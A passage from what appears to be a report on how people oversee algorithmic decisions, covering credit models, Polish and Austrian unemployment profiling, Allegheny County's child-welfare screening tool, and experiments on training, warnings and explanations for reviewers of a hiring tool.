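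The officers were specialists, and half of them approved more than 720 loans in the year. Even so, they did worse when tired or under pressure to approve more loans. In July 2024 the company began giving equal weight to the number of loans and how many borrowers defaulted when it judged the officers. After that, their comments were associated with larger gains, and the harm associated with hometown ties shrank. But tiredness and complicated cases hurt their performance more, perhaps because they were trying harder.

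People do worse when they replace the model altogether. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. Loans that an algorithm assessed earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans that people assessed. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. Liu (2022), who studied more than 30,000 loans by a Chinese lender, found that loan officers used fewer of the available figures than a machine-learning model did and gave too much weight to the most striking ones.

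Encouraging staff to question a recommendation may still help. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were urged to evaluate the AI's advice critically instead of accepting it automatically. This is different from telling them to distrust the advice, since they may well agree with it after examining it.

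### New facts and old facts

Together, these studies suggest that overriding a credit model tends to help when staff know something relevant that is missing from its data, and tends to do harm when they only give more or less weight to information the model already uses.

One of the Chinese loan officers wrote, "The client has a legal case pending, but he is the plaintiff." Suppose a model counts pending lawsuits without distinguishing who sued whom. The lawsuit raises its estimate of the borrower's risk of default from 10% to 25%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. If being the plaintiff doesn't raise his risk, the officer can correct the estimate to 10% and approve the loan.

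Suppose a member of the credit union applies for a car loan and already has two other loans. Her risk would otherwise be 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, but the model doubles the odds because of her debts. That makes them 2 to 9, a risk of about 18%, which is still below the limit. The clerk notices the two loans and rightly thinks that they make the application riskier, but she doubles the odds again even though the model has already counted them. She now puts the risk at about 31%, or odds of 4 to 9, and refuses the loan.

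Green and Chen mention double counting as a known problem in earlier research. Their participants had no private information. The bank staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had none either, and they gained nothing from overruling the AI. The suppliers' discretion helped most where the model had little data. The Chinese officers did worst with borrowers who had other loans, although the AI could use the national credit register. But Chen and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of these cases, and nobody has directly observed officers counting the same debt twice.

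Private information doesn't help if the person using it has the wrong motive. Loans approved by officers from the borrower's hometown turned out worse than others, even though such an officer may know more about the borrower than any model. The officer may have used that knowledge to judge the borrower, or may just have done him a favour.

Giving different weight to a known fact isn't always a mistake either. A credit union may accept an 18% risk of default from a member who needs a car to get to work, because it exists partly to serve such members. The repayment record alone can't show whether this choice about whom to help was right. The decision becomes a mistake if the clerk believes that needing the car makes the member less likely to default.

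A clerk at a small credit union may be well placed to learn facts that a credit score leaves out. She might know that a member's employer is about to reopen, or that the member missed payments during a divorce that is now over. She is less likely to know which facts the score already reflects. Unless the provider tells her which data went into it, she can't tell whether it accounts for the member's other loans. If she marks the member down for those loans, she could be correcting the score or counting the same debt twice.

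## What do welfare caseworkers do when a system scores their clients?

From 2014 to 2019, counsellors at Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Early figures show that they changed its result in about 1 in 170 cases. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, went against their software's strongest recommendation about a third of the time. Both groups knew casework rather than statistics, and the difference seems to have come largely from how their employers organised the work.

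### How Poland sorted the unemployed

Polish job centres can't help everyone who registers, so the labour ministry gave them a tool for deciding who could apply for what. The software took eight facts from the job centre's records, including the person's age, sex and time out of work. A counsellor supplied another 16 in an interview by choosing from fixed lists of answers. The software converted all 24 into points and used the totals to assign a profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes the three groups:

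- Profile I, 2–5% of the unemployed, was for people likely to find work soon. They needed little attention but might get money to start a business.
- Profile II, about two thirds, was for people who lacked skills or education but seemed promising. They could apply for the most help.
- Profile III, around 30%, was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, job centres offered them very little.

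The ministry had tuned the formula to produce roughly the group sizes it wanted. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, argue that the ministry fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis. They also found the data on unemployed people unreliable.

Counsellors were free to change a profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry figures showing that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed at least one profile, which means many knew how but rarely did it. Later research still put the share of changed profiles below 4%.

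A low override rate would be harmless if the tool were almost always right. But if it gave 5% of people the wrong profile, the counsellors would have caught fewer than 12% of the errors, even assuming that every change in the early figures corrected one. They could have caught more than half only if the tool was wrong about fewer than 1.2% of people, which is hard to believe of a formula tuned to produce groups of a chosen size.

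### Why the counsellors rarely objected

In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. The average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and most interviews in 2015 took no more than four minutes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska calculate that this left about 15 seconds per question, and suspect that counsellors skipped some questions.

Counsellors could accept the profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

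The ministry's handbook said counsellors could change a person's profile if his attitude didn't seem to match his answers. This made the override sound like a defence against people who lied to get more help, rather than a way to correct the software's mistakes. The ministry also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the possible answers from the client. One unemployed man told the researchers that he had never heard of the profiles and didn't know which one he had, so he could hardly have pointed out an error. The scheme also gave him no procedure for appealing.

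Counsellors could also save work by accepting a low profile for a client. At one job centre, they met people in profile II as often as once a week but saw some of those in profile III only twice a year. "I don't have to take care of them," one counsellor said of people in profile III. She believed many of them had registered only for the free health insurance, and she preferred to spend her time on people she could help. She had so many clients that she had little reason to question a result that meant less work for her.

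But 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence, because they could also shape the result before the software calculated it. For example, the question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, and none was homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought a client's only problem was the lack of an address. If the client was dirty, she ticked a lack of job-seeking skills. Some counsellors made sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

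None of this appears in the override rate. An office manager could similarly reword a job advertisement until the CV-screening tool advances the applicant she already likes, and her records would then show her agreeing with the tool.

### How the Polish scheme ended

Job centre staff rarely corrected the profiling tool, but in an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

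Poland's audit office found the system ineffective. It also found it potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court on a narrower point. In 2018 the Court ruled that it was unconstitutional for the government, rather than an act of parliament, to specify which data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

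The scheme therefore ended because of how the state had made the rules, not because the counsellors had failed to correct the tool. A better-drafted law might have left their 5-minute interviews in place.

### Austria's algorithm, lawful but abandoned

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a similar tool in 2016. It estimated a jobseeker's chances of finding work from facts such as age, sex, education, health and previous jobs. People with less than a 25% chance of working for at least six months in the following two years went into the lowest group, according to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. The AMS planned to concentrate its spending on the middle group because it believed expensive programmes did little for the other two groups.

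The AMS began piloting the tool in late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers in January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the tool from January 2021 onward, arguing that it lacked a proper legal basis and made the kind of automated decision that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The AMS replied that its advisers had the final say.

A court accepted this argument in December 2020, but Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, overturned the decision. Following the EU Court's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the judges held that a score can be an automated decision even if an adviser has the final say. Training and instructions might show that advisers would not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established how advisers would actually use it.

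This matters to employers because the AMS both calculated and used the score, whereas SCHUFA sold scores to lenders. A firm that runs its own screening tool therefore can't assume that the SCHUFA reasoning applies only to credit agencies.

On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for the AMS again. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* lists the arrangements that persuaded it. Advisers had to interview each jobseeker before making an assessment and depart from the score when they judged the person's chances differently. They could see an explanation of the result and ask a designated colleague in their regional office to check its plausibility. The algorithm couldn't overwrite their corrections, and the AMS tracked changes so it could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the score.

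The advisers could also add information the tool lacked. It sorted education into only three levels, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof noted that it took no account of motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

The Polish software also recorded counsellors' changes, but this made them nervous about disagreeing with it. The AMS meant to use its records to find advisers who agreed too readily, which is probably a better use of an override log.

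The court judged the Austrian system mainly by its rules, training and controls. It rejected the data protection authority's argument that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations anyway, finding no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive. The rules for the Polish tool also looked acceptable, since they let every counsellor change every result. Without figures on how Austrian advisers would have behaved under a full caseload, we can't tell from the judgment whether their oversight would have worked.

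The tool no longer existed when the court ruled. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything in autumn 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million. The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not revive the project, and that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations of that time. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless concludes that the decision supports the tool's continued use.

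### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports suspected neglect or abuse to Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave its call workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records on the family to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely each is to be reported again. The call worker sees a single score from 1 to 20, based on the highest risk for any child in the case. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

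The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could treat a family with a long history of contact with the authorities as if it had none. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. The fault had in effect created an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately, because it showed call workers false scores for real children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen.

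| Cases | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All cases that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation | 66% |
| Cases that it flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, score correct or too high | around 30% |

Among cases shown with the same score, the workers investigated far more of those whose scores were too low, so they were not simply following the number on the screen. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory flag, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

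The caseworkers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases flagged by mistake, compared with about 45% of all cases. Below the top band, they barely distinguished inflated scores from correct ones. They may have thought it worse to miss a child in danger than to visit a family unnecessarily. In the top band, they may also have wanted to avoid asking a supervisor.

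These percentages only approximate detection rates and false override rates, because a "correct" score is just the one the tool would have given without the fault, and the county did not expect staff to follow it every time. A call worker might reasonably close a high-scoring case because another investigator had just visited the family. But the investigators' findings suggest the workers were noticing real problems. When a displayed score of 11–15 was too low, more than half of the investigated families went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in that band.

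The call workers didn't ignore the tool either. They investigated about the same share of all cases as before the launch, but the mix of cases changed. Among cases with a removal score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers made up for many of the wrong scores, but they do not seem to have discovered the fault behind them, and the county's monitoring also missed it for some time. In many cases the workers may have listened to the call, read the records and decided to investigate without ever thinking that the score was wrong. An office manager who reads each CV could likewise correct her tool's individual verdicts and never learn that it loses the second page of every document.

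De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons the workers did well. The workers could hear the allegation and look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to read those records before the tool was introduced. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well, but they could not answer this with their data.

### Racial disparities and the tool's limits

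Black families come to the attention of child-welfare agencies more often than white families, so a tool that counts past contacts may give their children higher scores. The 2020 study found that racial gaps in investigations changed little after the tool came into use. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of decisions with what the algorithm alone would have decided. Under the algorithm alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

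The workers told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. The smaller gap is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the workers judged each child's risk correctly, because dropping cases at random from one group could also narrow it.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed and observed the county's staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The workers had been told little about how the tool worked, and learned about its weaknesses mostly by using it. Some guessed the score before looking and then tried to explain any surprise, and they compared notes with colleagues. They concluded, for example, that the tool gave high scores to families with many past reports, even when those reports had come to nothing. They also knew that it could not account for what the caller had just said.

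An office manager could likewise try to guess how the CV tool scores applicants, but she would learn more slowly because she has few vacancies and nobody to compare guesses with. The call workers' theories could also have been wrong, since seeing many scores doesn't reveal how the software calculates them.

Some of the workers in Allegheny felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often, but staff there still regularly departed from its score.

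### Experiments on public servants

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) used three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether civil servants would treat the same advice differently if it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which case records can't show. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

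Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, because neither members of the public nor the 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment followed the algorithm more than the human expert. But their test measures whether people give extra weight to advice because it comes from a machine. The teacher would still lose the job if someone accepted bad advice from either source, yet that person would show no automation bias on this test.

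The second experiment, on 904 members of the public, also tested selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, an office manager who has had no such warning may behave more like the public.

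Dutch police officers also trusted and followed advice more when it agreed with their own professional judgment. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a policing system, and found that explanations made no difference to the officers' trust. Favouring advice they agree with protects the public from some bad recommendations, because experienced officers won't accept advice that looks absurd. But it also makes officers least likely to follow good advice when their own judgment is wrong.

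Real decisions can follow a similar pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Discretion widened a racial gap in Kentucky but apparently narrowed one in Allegheny, so a law that merely lets a person overrule the software could produce either result.

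### Why the Polish counsellors deferred

The Polish counsellors and the Allegheny call workers differed in several working conditions that might affect how readily people defer. The table's last column shows the same conditions for the office manager at the 30-person company.

| | Polish job centres | Allegheny hotline | Office manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 5 minutes per interview | Enough to look up records | About 3 minutes per CV, if she reads it |
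| To disagree, staff must | Justify every change in writing | Get approval to close the highest-risk cases | Usually just change the verdict |
| Evidence besides the score | A short interview | The call and the county's records | The CV and the advertisement |
| Experience without the tool | Yes | Yes | Some, from occasional hiring |
| Superiors' expectations | Uniform results | Own judgment, with some pressure to agree | Up to the owner |

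Experience alone can't explain the difference. Polish counsellors had also chosen whom to help before 2014, and the ministry introduced profiling partly because it considered their choices arbitrary. Having to justify a disagreement can't fully explain it either, since Allegheny's staff closed about a third of the flagged cases even though closing each one required a supervisor's approval.

Time and evidence probably mattered more. A call worker who doubted a score could open the family's records and find something definite to show a supervisor. A Polish counsellor had only a few minutes of conversation with the client, which she had already recorded using the software's fixed answers. Those answers made up two thirds of the inputs, and she had little other evidence to contradict the result.

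The software also played a different part in the decision. In Poland it assigned the profile, which stood unless the counsellor reversed it. In Allegheny no decision was made until the call worker chose whether to investigate, and for most cases the score was only one thing to consider.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, and the two agencies are in different countries and differ in many other ways. But research on the Polish tool also attributes poor oversight more to circumstances than to individuals. *How Context Matters* found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee the system, and criticised earlier research for concentrating on mental limitations. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Human in the Loop* (2025) announced a seminar in which Sztandar-Sztanderska planned to argue from the same evidence that human oversight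 needs additional safeguards.

### Which of these conditions a small firm has

The office manager has some of the advantages of Allegheny's caseworkers. She can open the original CV, and she doesn't have to write to a ministry when she disagrees with the tool. An owner who reviews the applications personally also has no boss to fear.

She doesn't have as much time as the call workers, because the owner bought the tool to save hours of reading. When it marks the man from the restaurant "reject", she is in much the same position as a Polish counsellor, since the rejection stands unless she acts. Confirming it also takes him off her list, just as profile III left the counsellors with fewer clients to deal with.

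A ministry needs new staff and new rules to give counsellors more time, but the owner can give the office manager time by moving the payroll to another day, and can tell her to read the rejected CVs. The owner could also blame her the first time she overrules the tool and the new bookkeeper turns out badly. In a company of 30 people, one such remark might discourage her from overruling the tool again as much as the green warning in the Polish software discouraged counsellors.

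Her experience will be harder to replace. She hired people before the company had a tool, so she knows how to judge a CV without a score. If she leaves, her successor may learn the job with the tool's scores already on the screen.

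## Does training make a generalist a better overseer?

To meet the AI Act's literacy duty, many employers will probably send staff like the office manager on a short course. In some experiments, short lessons made people reject more of a system's advice. That helps only if the extra rejections are mainly of wrong advice, and not every experiment measured this. Most participants were students or people recruited online, tested in a single session.

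### A short lesson on how AI works

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson in general AI literacy on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a brief introduction. All of them then worked through eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's answers on the screen, four of which were wrong.

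The students who had read the full text rejected 51% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 44% for those who had read only the introduction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. The lesson therefore raised the false override rate without clearly raising the detection rate. Someone who rejected a screening tool's yes-or-no verdicts at the same rates as the full-text readers would reduce errors only if the tool was wrong more than 42% of the time. At the rates of those who read only the introduction, the threshold would be 30%.

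These rates are rough because there were so few students. Taking more time didn't clearly help either. Students who thought longer about wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who thought longer about correct answers rejected more of them.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short warning that AI performs worse on data unlike its training data significantly reduced people's overreliance on it. They also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), whose five-minute text reduced both excessive and insufficient reliance. Chiang and Yin's warning may have helped because it described when to doubt the AI, while a general list of ChatGPT's faults gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another. The equivalent for the office manager would be a warning that the tool's training data included few people who learned bookkeeping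 in a family business.

### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants pretended to be doctors and decided whether tissue samples showed a made-up disease by judging which of two colours was more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten of them, always making the same type of error. Before starting, some participants read a warning. In the first experiment, they read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, while in the other two they read only that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

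| Warning | Participants compared | Detection rate without warning | Detection rate with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 123 students | 71% | 87% |
| AI can be biased and make mistakes | 198 adults recruited online | 70% | 83% |
| The same general warning, tried again | 165 adults recruited online | 65% | 68% |

Participants rejected only 1–2% of the correct recommendations, with or without a warning. The warning therefore seems to have helped people catch errors in the first two experiments without making them reject good advice. But the difference in the first experiment was significant only in the second half of the samples, and there was no significant difference in the third experiment while the AI was on.

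Another group in the first experiment was told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information framed positively. They caught 80% of the errors, not significantly different from the result for the group told that 20% were wrong. Vicente and Matute still recommend emphasising the error rate. A provider could print "wrong about 1 applicant in 10" instead of "90% accurate" at no cost.

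In the third experiment, people without the AI judged 96% of the same difficult samples correctly, so the people with the AI could almost certainly have recognised its errors too. Even after a warning, people with the AI accepted about a third of those errors, so more lessons on telling the colours apart would hardly have helped.

After the AI was switched off, people who had used it without a warning got 24% of these samples wrong. Those who had been warned got 15% wrong, and those who had never used it got 6% wrong. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped protect people from adopting the AI's bias, but the evidence for this is weakened by the lack of a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups. Still, the results suggest that someone who learns to hire with a tool may keep making its errors when working without it.

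### Warnings in hiring

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a task closer to the office manager's work in *Check the box!*. For each of two management jobs, 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated everyone. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

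Some participants read that similar systems had made errors, along with an instruction to check all the relevant information. For the first job, they opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second, they spent twice as long as the control group reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. But they chose no better, making an average of 4.4 out of five possible correct choices for each job, while the control group made 4.1 for the first and 4.5 for the second.

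The warned participants nevertheless rated their own decisions more highly, partly because two of the four questions behind this self-rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings without checking. Similarly, if an owner asks whether a course helped, the office manager may say that she now checks more, but that doesn't show that she finds more errors.

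The task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement, since even the control group chose well. Participants who looked at more profiles tended to choose better, whatever instructions they had read. Kupfer and colleagues counted correct choices rather than overrides, so their results don't show whether the warning changed the detection rate and the false override rate in opposite directions.

### Explaining automation bias

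People may need to be told why they fail to check, as well as told to check. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs. A computer gave them instructions on which buttons to press. Six of the instructions were wrong, and a gauge or a map contradicted each one. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right.

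Students who learned that they could check the computer's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those who learned that they must check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on automation, what errors this causes and how to prevent them. They followed 2.59, so they detected 57% of the wrong instructions, compared with 36% for those told that they could check.

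This is some of the better evidence for training, though Skitka does not report whether the third group also ignored more of the correct instructions. The explanation did not change how often students missed events that the computer failed to announce. Adding a second crew member didn't significantly reduce either kind of error, so having a colleague sit beside the office manager may help less than expected.

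Among real staff, encouragement to question the AI's advice helped the loan officers in the field experiment that ASU News reported.

### Making the reviewer answer for the decision

Kupfer and colleagues told another group of participants that data protection law made them responsible for the choice and that they would have to explain it afterwards. These participants felt more responsible but did not check significantly more or choose better. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, also studied people choosing from applicants ranked by an AI. Those who looked at more of the information chose better, and neither stressing their responsibility nor explaining the AI's possible shortcomings changed this relationship.

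Psychologists had found similar limits in aviation long before. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making some professional pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whichever group they were in, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Accountability worked better in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students generally made more errors when their automated aid was 60% reliable than when it was 80% reliable, but those held accountable did not.

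How well people oversee decisions may depend on what they are held responsible for. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they made a decision, but not when they were responsible for how it turned out. An owner could therefore ask the office manager what she read before she rejected an applicant, instead of blaming her when a new bookkeeper disappoints. She can control what she reads, but even a careful choice sometimes turns out badly.

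### Practising on the system's errors

In signal detection terms, warning the office manager that the AI makes errors may only lower her threshold for objecting. Practice on cases with known answers could show her what those errors look like, which might improve her ability to tell wrong verdicts from correct ones.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated industrial plants. Kupfer and colleagues describe several experiments in which people saw an automated system fail during training and afterwards relied on it less and checked it more. That is encouraging, but relying on it less could also mean rejecting good advice. Vicente and Matute mention studies in which an AI's early failures made people less willing to follow it, and warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to do so.

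Kupfer and colleagues suggest programming deliberate errors into hiring tools and pointing them out to users who miss them. They did not test this, but its advantage over a single course is that users would keep practicing during ordinary work. The provider would have to make sure no real applicant lost a chance because of a planted error.

### Learning from how decisions turn out

Training people with feedback on real outcomes can mislead them. In Green and Chen's first loan experiment, participants who saw the model's estimates did worse if they also learned after each case whether the borrower had repaid. This may be because single outcomes depend heavily on luck. If a borrower with a 10% risk of default fails to repay, a participant may wrongly conclude that the model's estimate was too low and trust the model less next time.

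The office manager gets very little feedback, and none about the people she rejects. Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* reports three randomised experiments on how people use a model under limited feedback. How much they relied on the model depended partly on how often it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about.

Obvious cases are a poor test of a screening tool. If the tool rejects a lorry driver who has never kept accounts, the office manager will agree and may trust it more. But almost any tool would reject him, so her agreement is no evidence of how well it judges less obvious applicants, such as the man from the restaurant.

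### Knowing the job or knowing the model

None of these experiments directly compared people who know the job with people who know about AI. The evidence that AI knowledge helps is mostly correlational. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) of clinicians choosing treatments with AI advice. Those who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation than those who said they were "extremely familiar". But some of the recommendations they agreed with may have been right, and clinicians who know about machine learning may also differ in other ways.

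Job knowledge is more obviously useful, because an overseer needs it to recognise an error and to know what to do instead. In 47 of the 69 cases where the Estonian students rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they chose another wrong answer because they could not solve the puzzle themselves. The call workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, knew little about their tool but a great deal about reading a family's records.

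But experience doesn't reliably protect people. Experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the stronger AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose work Vicente and Matute cite, found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions.

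Kupfer and colleagues expect experienced recruiters to rely less on a system because they are more confident in their own judgment. That would reduce automation bias, but confidence can also lead to algorithm aversion. This may have happened with the managers who overruled job tests and hired people who left sooner.

For case review, knowing the job probably matters more than knowing how AI works. The office manager needs to understand that keeping a restaurant's accounts and filing its tax returns is bookkeeping, and an explanation of how a language model predicts the next word won't help her see that. But one or two facts about her own tool might be useful. For example, if she knew that it sometimes loses the second page of a CV, she would know which files to open first.

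### A half-day course for the office manager

On this evidence, a half-day course should spend little time on AI in general and most of it on practice with the firm's own tool. It could look like this:

| Time | Content |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | What the score measures, how often the tool is wrong and which applicants or files it handles badly |
| 20 minutes | Why people follow wrong advice, why they reject good advice, and an example of each |
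| 90 minutes | Practice on 30 CVs with the tool's verdicts, 10 of them wrong |
| 40 minutes | Going through the answers, including the correct verdicts that she rejected |
| 20 minutes | Writing down what counts as evidence that someone can do the job |

The practice CVs need errors with a definite answer, such as an unrecognised diploma or a missing page. The provider could prepare one set for all its customers, which would cost much less than each small firm making its own. Most of the wrong verdicts should be rejections, because those are the errors a generalist is least likely to discover at work.

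The trainer should count the correct verdicts a trainee rejects as well as the errors she catches. Suppose that before the course she rejects 4 of 10 wrong verdicts and 2 of 20 correct ones, and that afterwards, on a new set, she rejects 8 of 10 wrong verdicts and 8 of 20 correct ones. Her detection rate has risen from 40% to 80%, but her false override rate has risen from 10% to 40%. On the real list of 200 applicants, where the tool makes 20 errors, her final decisions would have contained 30 errors before the course and 76 after it.

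She should also know that the practice set contains far more errors than she will meet at work. She needs that many to learn from them in an afternoon, but if she then expects a third of the tool's verdicts at work to be wrong, she will object too often.

A firm can't count on the course working for long without repetition, because Puppart and Aru, Vicente and Matute, Kupfer and colleagues, and Skitka all tested people in the same session as the training. The office manager might next review applications six months later, after the provider has changed the model. Another 10 or 15 practice CVs just before each vacancy would refresh her memory and could include examples of the new version's errors.

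Even a good course won't enable her to see a pattern of discrimination by reading one CV at a time, or to recognise an error when the file contains no sign of it. It also won't give her time to read the 160 rejected CVs.

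## Does a better interface help?

Each small firm has to train its own overseers, but a provider can redesign a screen once for all its customers. The provider decides whether the office manager sees a reason beside the score, whether the AI's verdict appears before or after the CV, and which button takes the least effort. In experiments, some of these choices changed how many errors people caught. The most popular choice, adding an explanation, often just made people agree with the AI more.

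### Giving a reason for the score

If the tool rejects an applicant for "limited accounting experience" but his CV shows six years of it, the office manager can see the reason is wrong and override the rejection. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether people use explanations this way. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so each could in principle correct the other's mistakes.

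On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights of the words behind the answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews seemed to be an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

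A language model can now write an explanation of the AI's prediction for every applicant. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 320 laypeople, who predicted from a few facts whether someone had a high income or would pass a school course. Those who read a neutrally worded explanation by GPT-4o followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, but they were no more accurate. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, so a provider can't solve the problem by toning down the language. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) likewise found that written reasoning increased reliance on wrong suggestions in tutoring decisions, while highlighting the relevant text did not.

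Written explanations sometimes help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions each, with advice from an AI that was right on six of them.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Wrong AI answers they corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
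| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors. On visual puzzles, the language model's explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than the answer alone. In a separate test with 27 people, explanations of the puzzles raised confidence but not accuracy. The difference may arise because readers can check a verbal argument against the question but can't easily check a description of a visual pattern.

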